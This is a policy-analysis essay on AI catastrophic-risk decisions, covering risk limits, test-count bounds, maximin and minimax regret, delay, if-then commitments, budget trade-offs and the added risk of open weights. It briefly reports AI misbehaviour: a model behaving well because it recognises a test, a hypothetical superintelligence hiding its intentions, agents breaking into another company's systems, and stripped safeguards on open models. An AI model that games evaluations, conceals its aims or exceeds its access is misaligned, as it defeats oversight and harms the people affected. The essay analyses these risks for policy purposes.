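The Concorde regulators avoided this problem by setting a limit on the total risk and then dividing it. When US regulators simplified their rules for rocket launches, they replaced separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which left the total nearly unchanged. An AI regulator could similarly set a yearly limit for each company, or for the industry, so that a company couldn't increase its allowance by splitting one release into five. Even a yearly limit can fail to cover harms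 that develop slowly. Koessler and colleagues note that a group might need several years to build a biological weapon with a model's help.

The choice of baseline can hide the same accumulation. Suppose each developer may add at most 0.1 percentage points to the risk from the best model already available, and each new model adds 0.05. Every release meets the limit, but after 20 releases the total risk has risen by one percentage point. Ziosi and colleagues warn of this danger, and report that some developers compare a new model with their own previous one, while others compare it with a competitor's model or with human performance. Koessler and colleagues see a further problem if companies include the models they expect from competitors in the baseline, because each company could then justify acting recklessly by predicting that the others will.

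### What clean tests can show

A company may try to prove that it meets a limit by testing the model many times without a failure. If the true probability of failure per test is p, the chance of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 100 clean tests, the company can rule out only failure rates above about 3%. It needs about 3,000 clean tests to show that the rate is below one in a thousand, and about 3 million to show that it is below one in a million. If a single test fails, it needs about 4,700 tests in total to show a rate below one in a thousand.

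This bound is on the failure rate per test, not the probability of a catastrophe. A model that gives dangerous help in one in every thousand relevant conversations will do so about 1,000 times in a million, although most of those failures may lead to no harm.

The tests also have to resemble real use. Testing 3,000 versions of the same question provides much less evidence than testing 3,000 different questions, and criminals will look for the questions that the testers missed. A model might behave well because it recognises the test.

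Aviation engineers can't test an aircraft for the 3 billion hours needed to show that it fails less than once in a billion flight hours, so they combine several safeguards. The same approach could help an AI developer. Suppose a model complies with a dangerous request once in a thousand times, and a separate filter misses one dangerous answer in a thousand. If the two failures are independent, a dangerous answer gets through once in a million requests, and the developer can check each safeguard with thousands of tests instead of millions. But if the requests that get past the model also get past the filter, the rate is still one in a thousand. This is why the FAA tells manufacturers to look for common causes before they multiply probabilities.

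The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes research on using a model's internal workings to estimate the probability of failures too rare to find by testing. For example, suppose an action is catastrophic only if 20 internal features are strongly active at once, and each is strongly active in one case in 100. If the features are independent, the probability is (1/100)^20, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is far too small to measure by testing.

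In experiments, the center's methods had not yet done better than importance sampling, in which researchers test the rare inputs most likely to cause a failure and then correct for having chosen them. The approach also requires an automatic detector of catastrophic actions, and the center does not yet know how to build a reliable one. The assumption of independence matters as much here as it does for aircraft, because if the 20 features always became active together, the probability would be one in 100.

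## Acting now or waiting when the probabilities are disputed

A limit on the probability of harm helps little when people cannot agree on that probability. Decision theorists have proposed rules for such cases that require only a list of possible outcomes and how good or bad each would be.

### Maximin and minimax regret

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) describes the two best-known rules for choosing without probabilities. Maximin, which Abraham Wald studied in 1950, picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Leonard Savage found this too pessimistic and suggested minimax regret in 1951. An option's regret is how far it falls short of the best option in the same situation, and the rule picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

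For the company with the new model, there are two possible situations.

| Option | Value if publishing is harmless | Value if publishing leads to catastrophe | Worst value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish | +10 | −500 | −500 | 500 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Maximin and minimax regret both favour withholding. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) points out that the two rules, which people sometimes confuse, lead to the same choice only in special cases. They agree here because the possible loss is larger than the possible gain. If the catastrophe meant a loss of only 5 units, maximin would still favour withholding, since −5 is worse than 0. But the largest regret would be 5 for publishing and 10 for withholding, so minimax regret would favour publishing.

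Neither rule uses the probability of catastrophe, so both favour withholding the model whether that probability is one in ten or one in a billion. At one in a billion, publishing has an expected value of almost exactly +10, which the company would give up because of a danger that nobody seriously expects. A company that followed either rule could not publish a useful model if anyone could describe a possible catastrophe.

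The answer can also change when somebody adds a situation to the list. Suppose withholding might also lead to the 500-unit catastrophe, because defenders lack a tool the published model would have given them. The worst value is then −500 for both options, so they tie under maximin. The largest regret is 500 for publishing and 510 for withholding, so minimax regret now favours publishing. Dominitz and Manski warn that the chosen action can vary markedly with the situations the decision maker counts as possible. People who disagreed about probabilities may therefore end up disagreeing about which situations to include.

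### When precaution is justified

The precautionary principle is a looser rule with several versions. A weak version holds that a lack of decisive evidence of harm is no reason to refuse to regulate. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, finds this sensible and cites the 1992 Rio Declaration as an example. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law article, goes further and argues that the right to life in international law obliges states to act against existential risk from AI, even though scientists disagree about how likely it is. A strong version would forbid any step that might do serious harm. This is paralysing because withholding a model might do serious harm, as might releasing it.

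In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) asks when regulators should use maximin if they can list the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. He starts from the philosopher John Rawls's three conditions for using it: the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gaining more than the safe option guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcome of the other options. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned these conditions into a precautionary principle and added that the threat must be realistic. Sunstein notes that dismissing a threat as unrealistic already requires a judgement about its probability.

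The condition about gains is the hardest for AI to meet. Sunstein expects that eliminating the worst cases would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. He also imagines a society that faces 10, 20 or 1,000 possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with many smaller but more likely harms. If the society followed maximin, it might spend everything on the first catastrophe and have nothing left for harms with a 90% chance of happening.

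Sunstein defends maximin against economists who say that it requires infinite risk aversion. They assume that the chooser knows the catastrophe is improbable, but the rule is meant for people who don't know that. He concludes that maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the possible gains are similar, and the safe option doesn't require giving up too much. If waiting for more information would be imprudent, he thinks strong protective measures against a possible catastrophe are reasonable, even if some of them later prove unnecessary.

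He also thinks that complete ignorance of the probabilities is rare, and that regulators can usually give a range. They may not need maximin then, because every probability in the range may favour the same option. For the company, this is true of the range from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, whether the loss is 500 units or 25,000.

### Bengio's caution and Narayanan and Kapoor's condition

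In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio makes a general case for precaution. Because nobody knows how to ensure that AI smarter than humans would behave as its developers intend, and the result could be extinction, he wants very strong evidence before anyone concludes that there is nothing to worry about. Laws, regulators and treaties take years or even decades to set up, and nobody knows when such AI will arrive, so governments have to start while the danger is still uncertain. Some people fear losing the benefits of AI, and he replies that it may be worth finding a cure for cancer a bit later if the time is used to control the risks. He does not call for banning everything, and when he wrote the essay he thought that open models were plausibly doing more good than harm.

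Narayanan and Kapoor draw the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. They want governments to reject limits on AI development and choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". Monitoring wastewater for new pathogens would qualify, because natural pandemics alone would justify it. But the condition excludes every measure whose only benefit is to prevent a catastrophe, and the same standard would rule out buying fire insurance.

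A reader's comment below Narayanan and Kapoor's essay replies that policies should also be helpful on balance if the risk is high. Few people would object to a policy that helps whether the risk is high or low. The dispute is over measures that are worthwhile only if the risk is high, and judging those requires some view of how large the risk is. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and halves the probability of losing 500. If that probability is one in a hundred, the precaution prevents an expected loss of 2.5 units and is worth taking, but at one in a thousand it prevents an expected loss of only 0.25 units and is not. Narayanan and Kapoor's condition would exclude the precaution in both cases, and a regulator who demanded very strong evidence of safety would probably require it in both.

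### The value of waiting

The company can also publish the weights later, but nobody can recall them once they are published or make sure that every copy receives safety updates, as the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) explains. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) recommends that regulators who know little about an irreversible harm pay something now to keep the option of preventing it later. Economists give businesses similar advice. According to *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a firm that faces an irreversible investment with uncertain returns should generally require more than a positive expected value before it commits.

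Suppose that a delay costs the company 2 of its 10 units of benefit but halves the probability of catastrophe, because the company improves its safeguards and defenders have time to prepare. If p is the probability of catastrophe when the company publishes now, then

EV(delay) = (1 − p/2) × 8 + (p/2) × (−500) = 8 − 254p

| Probability of catastrophe if the company publishes now | Publish now | Publish after the delay | Never publish |
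|---|---|---|---|
| One in forty | −2.75 | +1.65 | 0 |
| One in a hundred | +4.9 | +5.46 | 0 |
| One in a thousand | +9.49 | +7.75 | 0 |

Publishing now and publishing later are equally good when 10 − 510p = 8 − 254p, which gives p = 2/256, or about 0.78%. Below that, the company should publish now. Between 0.78% and about 3.15% it should delay, and above 3.15% it should never publish. The dispute over whether the probability is one in a hundred or one in a thousand didn't affect the choice between publishing now and never publishing, but it does affect when to publish, since the company should delay at one in a hundred and publish now at one in a thousand.

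The result also depends on how much the delay reduces the risk. If the risk is one in a hundred, the delay has to remove at least 39% of it to be worthwhile. If the risk is one in a thousand, the delay isn't worthwhile even if it eliminates the risk, because the company would get 8 units, compared with 9.49 without the delay.

A delay can be valuable even if it doesn't make the model safer. Suppose the company uses the time to run tests that would reveal the danger in half of the cases where publishing would lead to catastrophe, and would withhold the model if they did. At a probability of one in a hundred, this delay is worth 5.42 units, almost the same as one that halves the danger. But if the company would publish whatever the tests showed, it would lose about 2 units by waiting and gain nothing. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* cites a similar caution from Adner and Levinthal, that a series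 of decisions counts as an option only if there is a meaningful choice left to make at the end.

Waiting might also fail to halve the risk because it could delay defenders more than attackers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models a company that withholds its weights while both groups look for substitutes. A state agency may be able to steal the weights or use a comparable foreign model, while the volunteers who maintain a piece of software have to wait. If attackers find substitutes faster, withholding delays defenders more. That alone doesn't make publication better, because publishing would also help less skilled criminals who couldn't have found a substitute.

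One way to help defenders is to give selected ones the model before everyone else. Suppose these defenders put protection in place at an average rate of μ per year, attackers acquire a substitute at a rate of λ per year, and the head start lasts τ years. In Commey's model, the probability that a defender is ready before both the attackers and the public release is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

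A one-year head start works about 70% of the time if defenders need five months on average and attackers need a little over a year (μ = 2.5, λ = 0.95). It works only 11% of the time if defenders need two years on average and attackers need three months (μ = 0.5, λ = 4), and in that case a longer head start hardly helps. The company should therefore find out how quickly defenders can use the model before assuming that a delay would halve the risk.

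Waiting keeps a company's options open, but a government that waits to regulate may let companies publish model weights that nobody can take back. A government can more easily repeal a temporary restriction, although the benefits lost in the meantime don't come back either. Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, adds that politicians tend to delay without good reason when precautions cost money now and the benefits are far off.

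### If-then commitments

A developer can also decide now what it will do later by making an if-then commitment. It promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model acquires a stated capability, and to delay the model if those safeguards are missing. Holden Karnofsky (2024) calls such capabilities tripwires in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*. These commitments are attractive because people who disagree about when a danger will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does.

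Suppose the company thinks there is a 10% chance that its model could help someone cause the 25,000-unit catastrophe, and a 1% chance that publishing a model with that capability would lead to the catastrophe. The overall probability is one in a thousand, so publishing without a test is worth about −15 units and withholding is worth 0. If a free test could detect the capability perfectly, the company could publish only if the model lacks it, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 units. An imperfect test can still help, but if it misses more than about 37% of dangerous models, the company would do better to withhold every model.

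Karnofsky looks for tripwires that might appear soon and would require safeguards too difficult to build at the last minute. There must also be a substantial chance of losses above $10 billion or a smaller but real chance of losses above $100 billion. His six candidates include the ability to guide a non-expert through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon, to find valuable software vulnerabilities much faster, and to automate AI research. He leaves out fraud because early cases would probably lead banks to improve their defences before the damage became too great.

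For each tripwire he proposes a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test a developer could run in practice. For example, the AI might guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a biological weapon. A model that passed might still be unable to help in a real attack, but no practical test could show this, so the developer should act as if the danger were real. Carpenter and colleagues raise the more basic difficulty that nobody knows what a weapon designed with AI would look like or how much damage it would do.

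Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 was the best-known set of such commitments. Anthropic says the policy had some success. The company built filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons and activated this level of protection in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of the 2023 announcement, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later required developers to publish such frameworks.

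The tripwires worked less well. Anthropic's models came to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies end. Anthropic added the safeguards anyway, but the evidence left its own staff unsure, so the company could hardly persuade rivals or governments to act on it.

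In February 2026 Anthropic replaced many of its commitments with public goals that it does not consider binding. Karnofsky, who had joined the company and led the revision, explains his reasons in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). The next level of safeguards would have had to withstand attacks by governments, and he saw no way to achieve that in time without pausing development, possibly for years. Declaring that a model had reached the threshold for those safeguards would therefore have been extremely damaging to the company, and he felt enormous pressure to find that it hadn't. He now doubts that any leading AI company would pause for long on its own because of such a policy.

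Critics thought Anthropic had broken a promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that the company abandoned commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader objects that a company hasn't committed itself to a pause if it can change the commitment at any time. Karnofsky replies that the early proposals included escape clauses and that he always expected the proposals to work mainly through regulation. Both points can be true. A promise can lead a company to build safeguards that are difficult but affordable, as the filters were. When keeping the promise would mean falling behind competitors, it probably needs a law to enforce it.

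### Waiting for the first small disaster

In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), Scott Alexander writes that he would campaign for precautions before a disaster "only when waiting until the first foreshock would be too late". His reason is that the public hates preparing for disasters but reacts strongly after they happen, as it did after the attacks of 11 September 2001, so campaigning in advance takes a lot of resources and earns little thanks.

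A takeover by superintelligent AI passes this test. Such an AI would hide its intentions until it was sure to win, and the research needed to prevent a takeover could take years. Criminal hacking with open models fails the test. It might do billions of dollars of damage, but Alexander expects the government to step in long before the internet collapses. He thinks bioterrorism mostly fails too. The median non-state attack listed on Wikipedia killed no one, and AI will make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. He believes an AI-assisted attack that killed two people would be enough to make the government ban open models.

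Alexander concedes that AI may progress too quickly for this. Bioterrorism is so rare that nobody may attempt an attack between the time AI makes attacks twice as effective and the time it makes them a thousand times as effective. That increase takes about nine doublings. The length of tasks that AI can complete has recently doubled every 3.5 months, and at that pace the interval would last about 31 months. The table uses invented rates of attempts to show the chance of at least one in that time, assuming that attempts occur at random at a constant rate.

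| Average rate of attempts | Nine doublings in 31 months | Twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| One every five years | 41% | 23% |
| One a year | 93% | 73% |

Alexander answers that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly, which would move the world from the first row towards the second. Even if it doesn't, he expects the hacking alone to get people's attention. This is plausible, but more attempts would not necessarily serve as a warning. An attack that would have killed nobody still kills nobody if AI doubles its effectiveness, and investigators would have to discover that AI had helped. A wave of hacking might lead to better computer security instead of rules about biology. A jump in capability could also eliminate the interval.

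A government needs time to act after a warning. If the interval lasted 31 months and an attack came at the very start, a law that took two years to pass would leave about seven months to spare. If progress were twice as fast, the law would come about eight months too late. Alexander expects a panicked government to act much faster than two years. Even so, a ban could only stop new releases, so it would have to come before anyone published the more dangerous model.

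He may also be too confident that a takeover would come without warning. He cites the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, as an example of how people react to disasters. But it was also a small case of AI acting outside its limits, so weaker systems may reveal the danger even if the strongest would conceal it. Such warnings are an unreliable safeguard, though, because people might take a later system's good behaviour as proof that they had fixed the problem.

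Alexander is advising campaigners who have too little political influence to waste any. A company that holds the only copy of a model's weights can delay publication without persuading anyone. It shouldn't risk causing the first disaster just because governments usually act after one.

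## Dividing effort between likely and unlikely AI harms

A government agency with a fixed budget for AI risks should compare how much harm each measure would prevent, rather than divide the money according to how bad each risk is. Spending on a terrible risk does no good unless it reduces that risk.

Suppose accidents and crimes involving AI kill 1,000 people every year, and one programme would prevent a fifth of those deaths, saving 200 lives a year. A second programme would reduce the risk of a catastrophe that has a 0.1% chance of happening each year and would kill 10 million people. That risk amounts to 10,000 expected deaths a year, ten times the toll from accidents and crimes. The second programme would save 1,000 lives a year in expectation if it lowered the probability of catastrophe by a tenth, but only 100 if it lowered it by a hundredth. The two programmes would save the same expected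 number of lives if the second removed 2% of the risk.

The expected number of lives a programme saves is the probability of the catastrophe multiplied by the deaths it would cause and by the share of the risk the programme removes. Whether the probability is one in a hundred or one in a thousand therefore matters no more than whether the programme removes a tenth of the risk or a hundredth, although people argue far more about the probability.

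Even if the catastrophe programme removes a tenth of the risk, it shouldn't necessarily get all the money. Suppose each programme costs $10 million, and each further $10 million spent on it saves half as many lives as the previous $10 million. The first four amounts of $10 million spent on the catastrophe programme would save 1,000, 500, 250 and 125 lives. If the agency has $40 million, it should spend $30 million on the catastrophe programme and the last $10 million on ordinary harms, where it would save 200 lives instead of 125.

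The agency can count deaths from accidents and crime, so it can find out within a few years whether the first programme works. It can never observe a fall in the probability of catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.09%, so a useless catastrophe programme could continue for a long time. The agency should allow for that in advance. If the programme has only a one-in-ten chance of working as intended, the expected number of lives it saves falls from 1,000 to 100.

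### What experts expect precautions to achieve

The Delphi study gives a rough idea of which risks precautions could reduce, because Saeri and colleagues also asked the experts for probabilities assuming that governments and organisations make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts against AI risks. The table compares some average probabilities of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. "Competitive dynamics" means that developers or states race each other and release unsafe systems.

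| Risk | No new precautions | Pragmatic precautions | Share of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% | 39% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

Precautions reduced the risks from dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics by about 10 percentage points each, although the risk from competitive dynamics was smaller to begin with. All 24 risks in the study fell, but none fell below 5%.

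An agency can't determine from these figures where its money would do the most good. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the largest risks may have fallen furthest because they are easier to reduce, because work on them has already begun, or because they had further to fall. The researchers described the precautions only briefly, so the experts may have imagined different policies. They also didn't ask what the policies would cost, and a 10-point reduction for $1 billion is a much better use of money than the same reduction for $100 billion.

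The experts' concerns are an even poorer guide to dividing effort. When each expert chose the three risks that concerned them most, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, more than chose any other risk. Competitive dynamics tied for the highest average severity score but wasn't among the top five concerns. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the concerns but only 20th by severity. The mismatch may be partly due to the method, since experts scored severity only in their own areas but could choose concerns from the whole list. They may also care about harms that the severity scale measures poorly.

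### When one precaution changes the value of another

Comparing measures one at a time works for programmes that cost a few million dollars. The economists Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show that it can fail when precautions take a large share of everything a society consumes. In their simplest example, two catastrophes will certainly strike on the same future date, and each will halve consumption. Society can prevent either one by giving up 35% of its consumption both now and on that date. Welfare is

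W = −(1/consumption now + 1/consumption later)

so a given loss hurts more when people are already poor.

| Catastrophes prevented | Consumption now | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

Society does best by preventing exactly one of the two catastrophes. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption, and is worth 40% if the other is still coming but only 33% if it isn't. An analyst who studied each catastrophe separately, assuming the other was still coming, would recommend preventing both.

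In their full model, Martin and Pindyck give each precaution a benefit B and a cost K, both measured by their effect on welfare. The best set of precautions is the one with the highest value of

(1 + the sum of the Bs) / (the product of the (1 + K)s)

Suppose preventing a large catastrophe has B = 1 and K = 0.5, while preventing each of two smaller ones has B = 0.6 and K = 0.25. Preventing only the large one scores 2/1.5 = 1.33, preventing all three scores 1.37, and preventing only the two smaller ones scores 2.2/1.5625 = 1.41. Society should therefore prevent only the two smaller catastrophes, even though it would choose the large one if it could prevent just one.

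Many small dangers can also make it harder to justify preventing a large one. Suppose people are strongly risk-averse and face many small catastrophes, each of which would cost 0.5% of consumption to prevent and is worth 1% to prevent. By Martin and Pindyck's formula, preventing a large catastrophe at a cost of 5% is then justified only if doing so is worth at least about 8.7%, because the small precautions compete for the same resources.

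Few AI budgets are so large that they have to be set together with budgets for other risks. Shulman and Thornley's package of precautions would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, or little more than 0.1% of US output. But Jones's model, which covers only AI, can justify spending 15.8% of output. A society that also wants to prevent pandemics and nuclear war can't simply calculate a budget that large for each risk separately and add them up.

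### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Some critics believe that warnings about extinction take attention from the harm AI does today. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop discussing "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords also warned that apocalyptic concerns must not distract policymakers. The paper adds that wealthy countries' fears about the future can hide present suffering in poorer ones.

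The best argument for this view is about institutions. People can worry about both kinds of harm at once, but parliaments have limited time for AI bills and regulators have a limited number of experts. Companies may prefer a debate about hypothetical future systems to one about their liability for products already on sale. Victims of fraud or discrimination usually have less influence over the agenda than companies and well-funded researchers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

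*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions the causal steps in one version of the distraction argument, which says that talk of extinction creates hype and investment, and that these distract from present harms. ChatGPT's success may have caused both the investment and the fear, and more investment doesn't necessarily mean less work on present harms.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about existential risk from AI change public opinion. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits,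 while a control group read none. All participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely various outcomes were, and how much those outcomes would matter.

The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, ratings of AI's ability to cause immediate harm rose by 0.18 points. In the second, people rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which gives the critics some support. But that drop narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses, and it did not appear in the larger third experiment. People in every group of the third experiment thought immediate harms were more likely than existential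 ones.

Hoes and Gilardi's findings are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about present harms, but much weaker evidence about the effects of years of news coverage. Participants could also rate both kinds of risk highly without having to choose between them, whereas a finance minister can't spend the same money twice. The study did not measure budgets, legislation or officials' time, which are the subject of the institutional argument.

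Governments differed in which AI risks they focused on in 2023, when warnings about extinction became prominent. President Biden's executive order on AI that October dealt with fraud, discrimination and privacy as well as catastrophic risks. The British government's AI Safety Summit, held days later, concentrated on the most severe risks. Neither case shows what governments would have done without the warnings.

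Even if attention to unlikely AI catastrophes were proven to distract from more likely harms, that would not show the attention was misplaced. If an agency moves $10 million from the first programme to the second, it gives up 200 lives to save either 1,000 or 100. Critics of the move would be right only if it saved 100.

### Measures that reduce two risks, or trade one for another

Some measures reduce both likely and unlikely harms. Better network security stops ordinary thieves and makes it harder to disable a power grid. If companies must report incidents, a regulator can spot a new kind of fraud early and may also learn that an AI system has evaded its controls before this happens on a large scale. But if companies only have to report financial losses, the regulator would miss an alarming failure that did no harm.

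An agency will undervalue a measure that reduces both kinds of harm if it counts only one. Suppose a security programme would prevent 150 of the 1,000 ordinary deaths and also remove 0.8% of the catastrophic risk, which saves another 80 lives in expectation. The programme that saves 200 lives does more against ordinary harm, and the one that saves 100 does more against catastrophe, but the security programme saves the most in total, at 230.

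Other measures reduce one risk and increase another. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (July 2026), Boaz Barak contrasts controlling AI with distributing it. The risk of misuse is a reason for control, such as restricting the best models to governments and trusted companies. But this could give a few people too much power, which is a reason to give many people access, including journalists and the bodies that oversee governments.

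Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, would handle cyberattacks and biological weapons differently. He expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, so he thinks spreading it among defenders matters at least as much as blocking attackers. He is less sure that AI will favour defenders against biological weapons, and he sees restrictions on what models will answer as a way to gain time for other defences, such as vaccines and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. He also recommends AI safety research because it would help in most of the bad scenarios he considers.

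Suppose a rule restricting the best models removes a tenth of the catastrophic risk in the earlier example, saving 1,000 lives a year in expectation. If the rule also adds one in 10,000 to the yearly chance that a small group uses AI to seize power, it is worthwhile only if the seizure would be less bad than 10 million deaths. People who agree on both probabilities could still disagree about how bad a seizure would be.

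Barak prefers narrow restrictions aimed at specific, measurable risks. This limits the power any restriction creates, but works less well for a danger that nobody can measure before it appears. OpenAI, where Barak works, sells access to its models and so has a commercial interest in wide distribution, although he writes that the opinions are his own.

### Ordinary harms that add up to a catastrophe

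The division between likely and unlikely harms may be misleading. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that an existential catastrophe could begin with smaller harms rather than a single superintelligent system. These harms could gradually weaken governments, markets and public trust until a shock that society would once have survived causes a permanent collapse. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the harms of existing AI may also worsen other existential risks.

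Kasirzadeh imagines a world in 2040 where deepfakes have made public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and surveillance has eroded trust in governments. Hackers then use AI to attack power grids on three continents. The blackouts bring down already unstable financial markets, distrust prevents a common response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

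One objection is that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is so interconnected that a failure in one region can spread everywhere, as COVID-19 did. But the world recovered from COVID-19, so the example doesn't establish that a collapse would be permanent. A second objection is that nobody can predict how so many small harms would interact. She answers that this is a reason to monitor them, with separate bodies watching different sectors and sharing their findings, alongside central oversight of the most advanced AI.

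Her scenario shows how a collapse might happen, but she gives no probability for it. Barak guesses that if the arrival of AGI goes badly, a combination of problems will be the cause. He compares such an outcome to the First World War, which no country intended to become a four-year global conflict.

The right budget depends heavily on the probability of catastrophe. Suppose AI harms that kill 1,000 people a year also create a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of a collapse that kills 10 million. That adds another 1,000 expected deaths a year. A programme that cuts both the existing deaths and the chance of collapse by a fifth would then save an expected 400 lives a year instead of 200. If the yearly chance of collapse is one in a million, the programme would save only two extra expected lives a year.

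An agency that takes this argument seriously should be selective about which common harms it spends more on, because some contribute much more to a collapse than others. Credit card fraud may cost more in an ordinary year than attacks on hospitals and power stations, but a society can recover from a great deal of fraud if its power grid still works.

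## What publishing a model's weights adds to the risk

While the company keeps its new model's weights private, people can use the model only through the company's service. The company can watch for abuse, ban users, improve the safeguards and withdraw the model. It permanently loses these powers when it publishes the weights. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five properties that distinguish open models from closed ones: more people can get them, users can modify them, users can run them on their own computers, the developer cannot take back copies, and the developer cannot see what anyone does with them.

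Publishing a model's weights helps both honest and dishonest users. Anyone can then run the model without going through an outside company, so a hospital can keep its patients' records private and a criminal can avoid being noticed. Access to the weights also lets researchers study how the model works and lets other people remove its safeguards. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that the model-sharing site Hugging Face offers thousands of versions of advanced open models without any safeguards.

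Sites that host models can delete a dangerous one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stops many casual users but not a determined one who finds another copy. Even after a deletion, flaws may survive in products that other companies have built on the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, warns that ordinary fine-tuning (further training for a particular use) can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards.

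Keeping the weights private doesn't eliminate the risk. Users sometimes write prompts that get around a closed model's safeguards, and thieves might steal the weights, although nobody had publicly confirmed such a theft by December 2025. The company should therefore compare publication with a closed release that has imperfect safeguards.

### Estimating the added risk

Kapoor and colleagues propose a way to estimate marginal risk for one kind of misuse at a time. The analyst describes the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources, and then finds out how much of the harm happens without open models and what defences already exist. The analyst next examines the evidence that open models make the harm worse and considers how easily defenders could adapt. Finally, the analyst states the assumptions behind the answer. The table summarises the two cases Kapoor and colleagues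 work through.

| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Sexual images of people without their consent |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Hackers, from individuals to states | Individuals and online groups who target acquaintances or public figures |
| Existing risk | Attackers have long had automated search tools | Photoshop and face-swapping came first; one bot made over 100,000 images |
| Existing defences | Layered security, rewards for reporting flaws, defenders' own searches | Platforms can take images down, but the software runs on ordinary devices |
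| Evidence of added risk | No known successful attacks with open models | Many real victims; open models made the images easy for non-experts to create |
| Ease of defence | Defenders can use the same models | Hard, because nobody can withdraw the models already in use |
| Main assumption | Defenders keep their access to the best tools | People will go on misusing models that are already public |

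They conclude that open models added little risk in the first case and a considerable amount in the second. So the clearest evidence of added risk in 2024 was for a common harm rather than a catastrophe. They also examined seven earlier studies of misuse, including one on biological weapons, and found that six had left out part of the analysis. Those six studies therefore didn't establish an added risk, though their findings may still be correct.

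The conclusion about software flaws is out of date. It assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. Two years later, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because that assumption looked unsafe. Estimates of marginal risk therefore need to be redone as models improve.

The result should also be expressed as an absolute increase in risk. Koessler and colleagues point out that the same percentage rise means far more deaths if the cause is heart attacks than if it is shark attacks. Similarly, a model that raises a risk from 10% to 11% adds 10,000 times as much risk as one that doubles a one-in-a-million risk.

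Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't weigh risks against benefits and can't cover dangers nobody has thought of. It also leaves out the possibility that AI escapes human control. Tse and colleagues leave this out too, because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it more likely. But once a model's weights are published, nobody can shut down every copy if it starts to misbehave, as a company could with a closed model. Without evidence either way, this difference is a reason to expect that publishing weights adds at least some risk.

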